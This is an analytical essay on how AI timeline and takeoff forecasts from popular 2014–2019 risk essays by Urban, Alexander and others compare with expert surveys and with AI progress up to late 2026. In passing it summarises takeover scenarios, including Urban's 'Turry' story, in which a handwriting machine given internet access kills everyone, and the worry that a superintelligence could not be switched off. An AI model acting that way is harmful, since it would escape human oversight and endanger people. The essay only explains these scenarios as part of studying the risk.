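# AI timeline and takeoff forecasts in popular risk essays of 2014–2019, and how they fared

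## What were these essays, and what did they forecast?

Between 2014 and 2019, a handful of writers published long introductions to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for readers new to the field. They worried that people would one day build a machine far more capable than themselves, fail to give it the right goals, and be unable to switch it off. Because the urgency of this risk depends a good deal on timing, they reported surveys of researchers' guesses about when AI would match people, extended trends in computer power, and described how fast a machine might go from below human ability to far above it. By December 2026, some of their dates had passed, and others were close enough to check against progress so far.

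Many of the ideas came from one book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, described the book as an attack on what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. Bostrom hedged on dates. In the passage Brundage quotes, he gives human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", and a non-trivial chance of coming considerably sooner or much later.

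Tim Urban brought these ideas to a mass audience. Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, condensed Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and many others into two very long posts full of jokes and drawings. He published the first, "The Road to Superintelligence", on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015, and Gizmodo Australia reprinted it. The second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", followed the same month. In *Wait But Why*, a short notice for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Guan (2015) recommended the pair as a perfect primer for the layperson. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought they were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's last big book, then corrected them passage by passage. Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the few organisations then studying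 the problem, so he was correcting Urban as someone who broadly agreed with him.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, followed in September 2016 with *Superintelligence FAQ*, a long set of questions and answers. He says his explanations loosely adapt Bostrom's book (Alexander, 2016). The FAQ is drier than Urban's posts, and readers on the forum LessWrong were still sending newcomers to it years later. An editor has since added notes about GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, but these are not part of Alexander's forecasts.

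Other introductions from these years were vaguer about time. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours wrote in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence this century. Robert Wiblin wrote in the charity's fuller profile of the problem that a growing number of experts expected it this century. The news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's explainer, "The Case for Taking AI Seriously as a Threat to Humanity", in December 2018. The research centre CHAI (2018), whose members Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell spoke to Piper, says the explainer runs from the basics of AI to the arguments that it could be dangerous.

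### Human-level AI, superintelligence and takeoff

Urban calls human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. His best-known date comes from researchers who were asked about something slightly different. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes their survey's definition, which a machine meets if it equals or beats an ordinary person in most professions. This is less demanding than Urban's definition because "most" allows some gaps, but it also requires manual work, which many professions involve and Urban's definition leaves out.

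Superintelligence, which Urban abbreviates as ASI, is intelligence beyond the human level. Urban borrows Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. But he then applies the term to anything from a machine slightly smarter than a human to one trillions of times smarter. Alexander defines it as a mind much more intelligent than any human, without listing fields. A machine that beats every mathematician but cannot run a small shop might qualify under one of these definitions but not another.

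Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Urban (following Bostrom) and Alexander both sort takeoffs into fast, moderate and slow, but they set different boundaries between the categories.

| Speed | Bostrom, as reported in Urban, part 2 | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Days or weeks |
| Moderate | Months or years | "Relatively quickly": one to ten years in his examples |
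| Slow | Decades or centuries | Decades or centuries |

The disagreement about weeks matters less than the disagreement about when a takeoff starts. In Urban's account of Bostrom, it starts once a machine has reached human level. Alexander also includes the approach, so his takeoff covers AI's rise from below human ability to above it. If AI spent eight years climbing from the level of a dim adult to that of an average one, then surpassed everybody in three days, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition and moderate by Alexander's.

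Why would anyone expect the fast kind? Bostrom's reasoning, which Brundage summarises, rests on a simple ratio:

$$\text{rate of growth in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers supply the effort, optimization power grows only as fast as their teams and budgets. Bostrom then supposes a "crossover point", after which the AI does most of the improving. A smarter system then supplies more effort, which makes it smarter still, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as steeply. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Its result is usually called an intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965.

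Summaries of Bostrom's view differ on how confident he was in a fast takeoff. Urban wrote that Bostrom considered it the most likely scenario. Brundage attributed a more guarded view to him, that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded" and that people should take the possibility of a fast or moderate one quite seriously. Brundage added that Bostrom's book hardly settles the issue. Urban also wrote that many thinkers in the field expected a very quick jump. Muehlhauser agreed but noted that they were a minority. The survey Urban used in his second part supports Muehlhauser, since its median respondent gave only a 10% chance to superintelligence arriving within two years of human-level AI.

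### Forecasts, reports and illustrations

A writer's own forecast can turn out wrong, and so can one the writer reports from someone else, though that error belongs to whoever made the forecast unless the writer misreported it. An illustration with years attached can't be wrong in this way, because nobody claimed the years were right. Readers have tended to remember all three as things the essays "predicted". The main claims are sorted by kind below.

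| Source | Claim | Date or span | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, quoted by Brundage | Human-level AI has a "fairly sizeable chance" | By mid-century | General uncertainty | Forecast, summarising expert opinion |
| Urban, part 2 | Median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI | 2022, 2040, 2075 | Survey median | Report |
| Urban, part 2 | Superintelligence: "a very reasonable estimate" | 2060 | Survey median plus a guess | Urban's own estimate |
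| Urban, part 2 | Kurzweil expects AGI, then the "singularity" | 2029, 2045 | One person's dates | Report |
| Urban, part 2 | Bostrom thinks superintelligence could come at any time in a wide range | "10 years from now" to 2100 | General uncertainty | Report |
| Urban, part 1 | An affordable computer rivals the brain's raw power | 2025 | Hardware projection | Forecast, from Kurzweil's trend |
| Urban, part 1 | Scientists reverse-engineer the brain, on "optimistic estimates" | 2030 | Task date | Report |
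| Urban, part 1 | AI at the "village idiot" level is "suddenly" smarter than Einstein | Just afterwards | Passage through the human range | Forecast |
| Urban, part 1 | AI goes from a four-year-old's understanding to superintelligence | Within two and a half hours | Self-improvement | Illustration |
| Alexander | Leading AI scientists on average expect human-level AI | "As early as 2040" | Survey median | Report |
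| Alexander | The top supercomputer is a hundred times faster than 2016's | 2026 | Hardware projection | Forecast, if the trend holds |
| Alexander | AI reaches village idiot, average human, Einstein | 2050, 2054, 2055 | Passage through the human range | Illustration |
| Alexander | AI speeds up from a breakthrough every nine days to one every second | 1 January to 29 March | Self-improvement | Illustration |
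| Alexander | Superintelligence arrives | Decades to centuries away | General uncertainty | Forecast |
| Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* | Median answer for human-level AI at a 2015 conference; some guessed hundreds of years | 2045 | Survey median | Report |
| 80,000 Hours | Many experts see a significant chance of superintelligence | This century | General uncertainty | Report |
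| Muehlhauser | Machine translation stays below a mid-level human translator | At least ten more years, so to 2025 | Task date | Forecast, in reply to Urban |

The essays give few dates for particular tasks. Urban and Alexander wrote about when machines would match people overall, and the clearest forecast for a single task, translation, comes from the man who corrected Urban. Surveys from the period covered specific tasks in far more detail.

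Urban's date of 2060 for superintelligence was partly his own estimate, since nobody had asked the experts for that year. He took their median date of 2040 for human-level AI and added twenty years, his guess at how long the median respondent would have allowed for the next step. He says so when he does the sum, but by the end of the same post he writes that the "median expert" put the moment at 2060, and a reader who skimmed would have remembered it that way. He also cited a poll with earlier dates, which the author James Barrat ran at a conference on AGI. In that poll, 42% expected AGI by 2030 and another 25% by 2050.

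Urban's scenario of a computer that comes to understand the world as well as a four-year-old is harder to classify. In the first part of his essay, the computer reaches that level and within an hour produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes after that, it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban introduces the scene with the words "this could happen", which makes it an illustration. But a few paragraphs earlier he had assured readers that everything he was about to say was real science and real forecasts. He also held, without qualification, that AI would stay at human level only for a brief instant before racing onwards. That claim is a forecast that events can count against, even though the exact times in the scene are only illustrative.

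The second part tells a similar story about Turry, a handwriting machine whose makers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on writing thank-you notes. Urban calls this "a little story" and gives no date for its events. He wrote it to explain how a harmless goal could lead to disaster.

Alexander was more careful to mark his numbers as illustrative. To explain a slow takeoff, he invented a scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, a village idiot 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200, and warned in capital letters that IQ does not work this way. In his example, computers gain two points a year, matching rats in 2020, the average human in 2070 and Einstein only in 2120. The arithmetic is slightly off, because the twenty points between rat and chimp should take ten years and Alexander allows fifteen, which suggests that the exact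 years mattered little.

He then argues that the scale itself is wrong. Evolution needed about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, and only about five million to get from chimps to humans, while the distance from an average person to Einstein took no evolution. He therefore moves rats up to 30 and chimps to 60, and puts people in the last ten points, with the village idiot at 90, an average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. At the same two points a year, computers still reach the village idiot in 2050, but now they pass the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot. Alexander's point is that steady progress can look either gradual or abrupt, depending on how closely people are bunched together on the scale. Evidence can test that claim about bunching, but not the dates, such as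 2020 for rats or 2055 for Einstein.

In Alexander's other scenario for a moderate takeoff, AI is at the level of a young child in 2047, still short of a smart adult in late 2065, and far beyond Einstein in 2066. He explains that he took these dates from the history of programs that play the board game Go and added fifty years to each. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

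### What the dates were for

The writers wanted the dates to support a practical conclusion, that the problem deserved work straight away. The remark they had to answer was one by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander took the comparison literally. A hundred colonists land on a planet with room for ten billion, their number doubles every twenty years, and they agree to think about crowding once Mars is three-quarters full. By his reckoning that day comes after 458 years, with six years left. (Doubling every twenty years in fact gives about 523 years, with eight left. The moral survives.)

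Muehlhauser passed on to Urban's readers a different comparison from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would probably not wait until it arrived to prepare. Yet hardly anyone was preparing for advanced AI. 80,000 Hours put total funding for research on the risk at well under $10 million a year, and GiveWell found that two of the main institutes in the field had annual budgets of about $1 million each.

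Critics often missed that this reasoning does not depend on AI arriving soon. Brundage complained of newspaper pieces that tried to refute the worry by listing things AI could not yet do, when Bostrom's argument already allowed that the wait could be decades. The Future of Life Institute went further and treated certainty about the date, whether early or late, as a myth. After giving the 2045 median, it concluded that "we simply don't know", and it compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Alexander argued similarly at the end of his FAQ that little would have been lost by starting early if superintelligence turned out to be centuries off.

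A median that was wrong by twenty years would not much weaken an argument like that. But Alexander's case for starting early did depend on a moderate or fast takeoff. He conceded that if AI were going to improve slowly, over decades or centuries, planning in 2016 would be as silly as Ng said, because the people of 2070 would have far more to plan with. The Future of Life Institute argued instead that the safety problems were difficult and might themselves take decades to solve, which would be a reason to begin early however gradually the machines improved.

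## Where did the 2040 and 2060 dates come from, and were the surveys reported faithfully?

Urban's 2040, Alexander's 2040 and Wiblin's 2050 all come from one short questionnaire. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who worked with him at Oxford, sent it out between November 2012 and May 2013, partly to gather material for *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results for each group of respondents, so readers can check the essays' figures against them.

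### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

They wrote to about 550 people in four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and they often doubted large claims about easy progress. The AGI group had attended two meetings in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, and its members thought the field should go back to pursuing that goal directly. The EETN group belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The TOP100 group came from a list of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

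Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid the associations of existing terms. They defined it as a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. They later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". They also estimated how likely superintelligence was within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30.

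| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

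All the dates and probabilities are medians. Urban copied the bottom row correctly. But three of the four groups gave 2048 or 2050 for a 50% chance, while the pooled median was 2040. The AGI enthusiasts replied at more than twice the rate of the most-cited researchers and supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. Presumably many people in the other groups also picked 2040 because it is a round number. Müller and Bostrom wrote "2040-2050" in their abstract, which is a fairer summary than either year alone.

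Muehlhauser objected to the pooling in his 2015 reply to Urban. He said the combined figure included people who were mostly not AI scientists, and advised using the TOP100 answer of 2050 instead. "Not a big difference, though," he added. His description fits the philosophy conference better than the whole sample, in which 107 respondents gave computer science as their main discipline and only 20 gave philosophy. Still, his advice was sound for reporting what leading researchers thought. He had already followed it in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, a month before Urban's first post. That article used only the TOP100 answers and mentioned that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to.

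The TOP100 sample is also small, since only 29 of the 100 people on the list responded. People who think the whole question is confused were probably the least likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether non-respondents thought differently, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random from PT-AI and TOP100 and urged them by email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than the original TOP100 respondents had, which is mildly reassuring, but two extra answers are too few to correct for non-response bias.

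Urban also made the sample sound larger and more uniform than it was when he described it in Wait But Why as "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". The survey received 170 replies from fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups twice. Two of the groups, the Greek association and the TOP100 list, were not conferences.

His reading of the 90% figure is less sound. He told teenage readers that over half of the experts were almost certain AGI would arrive within the readers' lifetimes, because the median year for a 90% chance was 2075. But 28 respondents answered "never" to the 90% question, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, only about half of the 142 people who named a year gave 2075 or earlier, which is 71 people, or about 42% of all 170 respondents. Including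 the "never" answers would then barely change the 2040 median, since only seven people answered "never" for a 50% chance, but it would push the 90% median some way past 2075.

The experts disagreed widely. For a 50% chance, the mean year was 2081, four decades after the median, with a standard deviation of 153 years. The median is the better summary because a few very late answers can raise the mean a lot, but a reader who saw only "2040" would not have guessed how much the answers varied. Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to "gauge the perception", and they did not offer the results as well-founded predictions.

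### How Urban got from 2040 to 2060

Respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years of HLMI and a 75% chance of arriving within 30. Urban added twenty years because he guessed that they would have given it a 50% chance of arriving within that time.

Strictly, the two answers say only that the figure lies somewhere between 2 and 30 years. To narrow it down, one has to assume something about the shape of the curve between them. The simplest assumption is a straight line:

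$$2 + (30-2)\times\frac{50-10}{75-10}\approx 19 \text{ years}$$

On a straight line, superintelligence is as likely to arrive in the twenty-fifth year after HLMI as in the third. That is an odd thing to believe about a process that might feed on itself. If self-improvement works, the wait should be short, and if it doesn't, the wait could be very long. A lognormal curve, which puts a bell curve on the logarithm of the waiting time, has roughly this shape. On a bell curve, the 10% point lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle and the 75% point lies 0.67 above it, so the two survey answers fix the curve:

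$$\ln 2=\mu-1.28\sigma,\qquad \ln 30=\mu+0.67\sigma$$

Solving these gives σ ≈ 1.39 and μ ≈ 2.47, so the median wait is $e^{2.47}$, or about 12 years. Urban's sum comes to 2059 with the straight line and 2052 with the lognormal.

Adding the two medians is also a problem because their sum can differ from the median of the experts' individual sums. Suppose one expert expects HLMI in 2030 and superintelligence 5 years later, another says 2040 and 40 years, and a third says 2060 and 10 years. The median date is 2040 and the median wait is 10 years, which add up to 2050. But the three experts expect superintelligence in 2035, 2080 and 2070, and the median of those dates is 2070. Urban's "median expert" combines the middle answers to separate questions, and there may be nobody in the sample who holds both views.

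Adding the two medians can give the wrong date even for a single expert. A wait can't be shorter than zero but can overrun by a century, so the possible delays extend much further on the late side, and the median of the total usually falls later than the sum of the two medians. To estimate the size of the effect, we can imagine a person who gave the pooled median answer to every question. If we also fit a lognormal curve to that person's dates for HLMI and treat the two waits as unrelated, the median date for superintelligence is near 2060, about eight years later than the simple sum. If whatever delays HLMI also delays the next step, the date moves back towards 2052. So Urban's wait was probably too long and his method of adding was biased early, but the errors happened to cancel, and 2060 is a reasonable number for the pooled sample.

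The main weakness of the 2060 date is that it comes from a pooled sample. Repeating Urban's sum for each group, with the lognormal and then the straight line, gives 2047 to 2055 for the AGI conferences, 2067 to 2072 for PT-AI and 2075 to 2077 for the Greek association. The TOP100 group needs no curve, because its median respondent gave exactly 50% to superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. Adding 30 years to the group's 2050 date for human-level AI gives 2080. Only the AGI conference group, made up of people committed to building AGI, has a date earlier than 2060, yet Urban presented 2060 as the opinion "right in the center of the world of AI experts". Muehlhauser was right that switching to TOP100 makes little difference to the date for human-level AI, which moves ten years, from 2040 to 2050, but the date for superintelligence moves twenty years, from 2060 to 2080.

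The definitions don't quite match either. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that greatly surpasses every human "in most professions", while Urban's superintelligence had to greatly surpass them in practically every field. Urban's version is harder to build, so respondents would presumably have given it a later date.

Muehlhauser's other correction was that only a minority expected a very quick jump to superintelligence. The support for this is clearest among the most-cited researchers, who gave a jump within two years only a 5% chance. Across the whole sample the median was 10% but the mean was 19%, as one would expect if most people thought a quick jump unlikely and a smaller number thought it quite likely. Müller and Bostrom also concluded that experts gave a fast takeoff a low probability.

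Muehlhauser's own summary overstated one finding. In his World Economic Forum article, he wrote that AI scientists expect superintelligence to follow HLMI "within the next few decades", but the TOP100 respondents gave that only a 50% chance of happening within 30 years.

### "As early as 2040", with superintelligence "shortly after"

Alexander summarized the survey in one sentence of his FAQ. He wrote that leading AI scientists "on average" expect human-level AI "as early as 2040" and machines above that level "shortly after".

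Nearly every part of that sentence suggests an earlier date than the data support. The leading scientists in the survey, the TOP100 group, gave 2050. The 2040 figure comes from the pooled sample, which also included philosophers and AGI enthusiasts. "On average" is true of the median, but the mean was 2081. "Expect" here means a 50% chance, so the typical respondent thought it equally likely that 2040 would pass without human-level AI.

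Alexander's "as early as" is defensible, because it suggests the near end of a range and the published abstract did say 2040 to 2050. But the survey figures don't support "shortly after". The most-cited researchers gave a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 50% chance within thirty. Even the pooled figures imply a typical wait of one to two decades. Because Alexander used the sentence to introduce a discussion of fast takeoffs, it would have given readers the impression that most researchers expected something close to one.

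### Barrat's poll

Urban backed up the survey with Barrat's poll, describing it as recent and its results as "pretty similar". The poll dated from 2011, when Barrat and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, emailed people who had been to that year's AGI conference and asked when AGI would be "effectively implemented". Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations.

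Respondents picked from fixed periods and were told to think of AGI "however I define it", so one person might have had in mind a program that could hold a conversation, and another a machine that could run a hospital. Mills also notes that many of those who left comments complained about how Barrat and Goertzel had set up the survey.

Who was surveyed matters even more. People go to a conference on building AGI because they think it can be built, and mostly because they think it might happen during their careers. Urban found it striking that only 2% of those polled answered "never", but that was one person out of sixty. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% said never and another 41% said it would take more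 than fifty years. That question set a higher bar, but this surely doesn't explain the whole gap between 2% and 41%.

Barrat's results also did not give Urban an independent check on 2040. The same community supplied the largest group in the Müller and Bostrom survey, so he should have expected some similarity. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed the evidence on timelines and found this weakness in most such surveys, whose participants were either mostly not AI scientists or mainly people already working on human-level AI or enthusiastic about it.

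### The 2016 survey and its two answers

A 2016 survey had a better sample. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a small research group in California, worked with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views. They published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

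They kept the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition had only required machines to carry out "most professions" "at least as well as a typical human". Under the stricter definition, the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

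A smaller set of respondents got a different version. They first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when *all* occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build a machine to do it better and more cheaply than a person. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2138, 122 years after the survey.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job better and more cheaply too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 77 years later. Some respondents may have thought of a job as more than a list of tasks, or taken "task" to mean something small and well defined, although the definition covered *every* task. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap,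 because the jobs question was only about whether the machines could be built.

This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by wording alone, and the survey found a second one. Half the respondents named the year by which an event had a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. Consistent forecasters should give matching answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, reports that the median respondent asked for a year put an even chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. The second question should have said 50 years, but the typo makes the comparison exact. Asking for a probability also produced later forecasts for every occupation.

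The two effects together produce very strange numbers. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while their median for full automation within 20 years was 0.01%, a thousand times lower.

Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, which brings earlier answers than asking for probabilities, so their 2040 and 2050 would probably have come out later with the other question. Grace and her colleagues found no clear evidence on which version gives better forecasts, so they averaged the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%, which gave the 45 and 122 years. The plain medians, among people who named years, were 40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation. The headline result can reasonably be stated in several ways, from 40 years to 122, depending on the question and the method.

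The plain median is the right figure to compare with the older survey, because respondents answered the same kind of question. AI Impacts gives it as 2057, seven years later than the TOP100 answer, which is a small difference given how much stricter the new definition was. The two groups nearly agreed on the wait for superintelligence. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and 50% within thirty, so Urban's sum would add thirty years to 2057 and give about 2087.

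Forecasts also varied by where researchers had taken their first degree. Those with a first degree from Asia collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with one from North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no detectable difference.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggests that the researchers answered so inconsistently because many of them had no opinion until someone asked for one. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". The choice of word wouldn't change the answer of a committed supporter or opponent, but it might change the answer of someone making one up on the spot. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms, and had perhaps never tried to predict when all human work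 would end. Alexander's explanation seems right, and it counts against the earlier surveys as much as this one. Müller and Bostrom used a single wording, so nobody could see how much a different one would have changed the answers. The gap found in 2016 was still more than sixty years in later rounds, including one in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers.

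### Who passed on both figures

Urban and Alexander published their introductions before the 2016 results came out, so they can't be blamed for leaving them out. Writers from mid-2017 onwards had no such excuse. The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives both figures in one sentence, 45 years for all tasks and 120 for all jobs, but doesn't mention that they conflict.

Alexander reported both dates in a June 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, giving them as 2062 and 2139, counting from 2017. He warned that the earlier date was "a bit misleading" on its own, and wrote that the gap between the two made it hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the matter. He made one error, reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2037 when the researchers had given 10%.

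Wiblin gave neither figure in his profile for 80,000 Hours, but he may have written it before the results appeared, since its latest spending estimate is for 2017. He used only the TOP100 group, and reported it more carefully than Urban or Alexander had reported the pooled numbers. He noted that only 29 of the 100 had replied, quoted the definition, and gave the 10% date of 2024 next to the 50% date of 2050. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also gives neither figure. It mentions several surveys but quotes dates from only one, at the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where most of the researchers guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060. Its conclusion that the experts disagree still fits the 2016 results better than any single date does.

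In the same June 2017 post, Alexander revisited the survey behind his own FAQ. He now described its sample as including people from "wackier subbranches of AI research" and noted that its most mainstream group, the top hundred researchers, had said 2050. Muehlhauser had made the same correction to Urban two years earlier. Alexander's FAQ still gives 2040, even in the version with an editor's notes about GPT-4.

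## Has human-level AI arrived, and how do the dates look now?

The survey respondents behind Urban's 2040 date gave even odds of human-level AI by that year, which is still thirteen years away in December 2026, so nobody can call that forecast right or wrong yet. But they also gave a 10% chance by 2022, and the two forecasts together imply a probability between 10% and 50% for the end of 2026. A reader who can decide whether human-level AI has arrived can score that probability now.

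### Scoring a forecast before its date

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the usual tool in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. The Brier score takes each stated probability $q$, subtracts the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares the difference, and averages over all $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The squaring also rewards honesty. If a person believes an event has probability $p$ but states $q$, the score they should expect is

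$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

To get a number for the end of 2026, the simplest method is to draw a straight line from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040:

$$10\%+40\%\times\frac{4}{18}\approx 19\%$$

Assuming a constant yearly risk between the two dates gives 21% instead, so the shape of the line changes the estimate little. The table gives scores for that forecast and three others.

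| Forecast | Chance by end of 2026 | Score if human-level AI has arrived | Score if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled medians (10% by 2022, 50% by 2040) | 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Most-cited researchers (10% by 2024, 50% by 2050) | 13% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| A flat 1% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sceptic who said 1% scores better than the pooled forecast by less than 0.04 if human-level AI has not arrived, and worse by more than 0.3 if it has. Their expected scores would be equal if the true chance had been about 10%, halfway between the two forecasts. So for a reader who thinks the chance in 2013 was higher than that, the pooled forecast was the better one, even if human-level AI has not arrived.

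A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a 19% chance fail to happen about four times in five, so a 19% forecast will usually look a little too high even if it was sound. Scoring the same forecast again every December wouldn't help much, because all those scores would depend on the same arrival date.

Like Urban's 2060, the 19% summarizes a group's answers and need not match any one person's forecast. Suppose a third of the respondents had put the chance of human-level AI by 2026 at 55% and the rest at 1%. The average would be 19% and the median 1%. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, the first group would score 0.30 and the second 0.0001, and nobody would score near 0.04. The scores of 0.66 and 0.04 therefore apply only to the summary that Urban printed. Grading the experts themselves would require fitting a curve to each person's answers and scoring each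 person separately.

### Most professions, as well as a typical person

Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. When Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, launched the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, he suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported his remark alongside a more cautious one from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of unfamiliar puzzles that Astra had almost completely solved. The foundation called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

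For the 2040 date, Müller and Bostrom asked only that a machine match a typical person in most professions. AI arguably does so already, since typical bookkeepers and lawyers make mistakes, and AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work done through a computer's screen, at about 40 minutes a task, and shows it filling in a tax form and formatting a legal document. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough for most knowledge work but is held back by confusion, lack of initiative, a poor grasp of its situation and a habit of making things up.

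Progress on long software tasks is the best numerical evidence on that side. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are nearer four. At the start of 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives its author's median guess for the end of the year as 24. A model released two and a half months after that one reached about twelve. By the autumn Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest public models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, roughly a working week.

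Measurements from inside the companies look very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents (models that work through a job on their own) finished its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are fast gains, but the agents still failed to finish most of these tasks unaided, so someone would need to check all of their work.

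In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used such data to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, or nearly nine hours.

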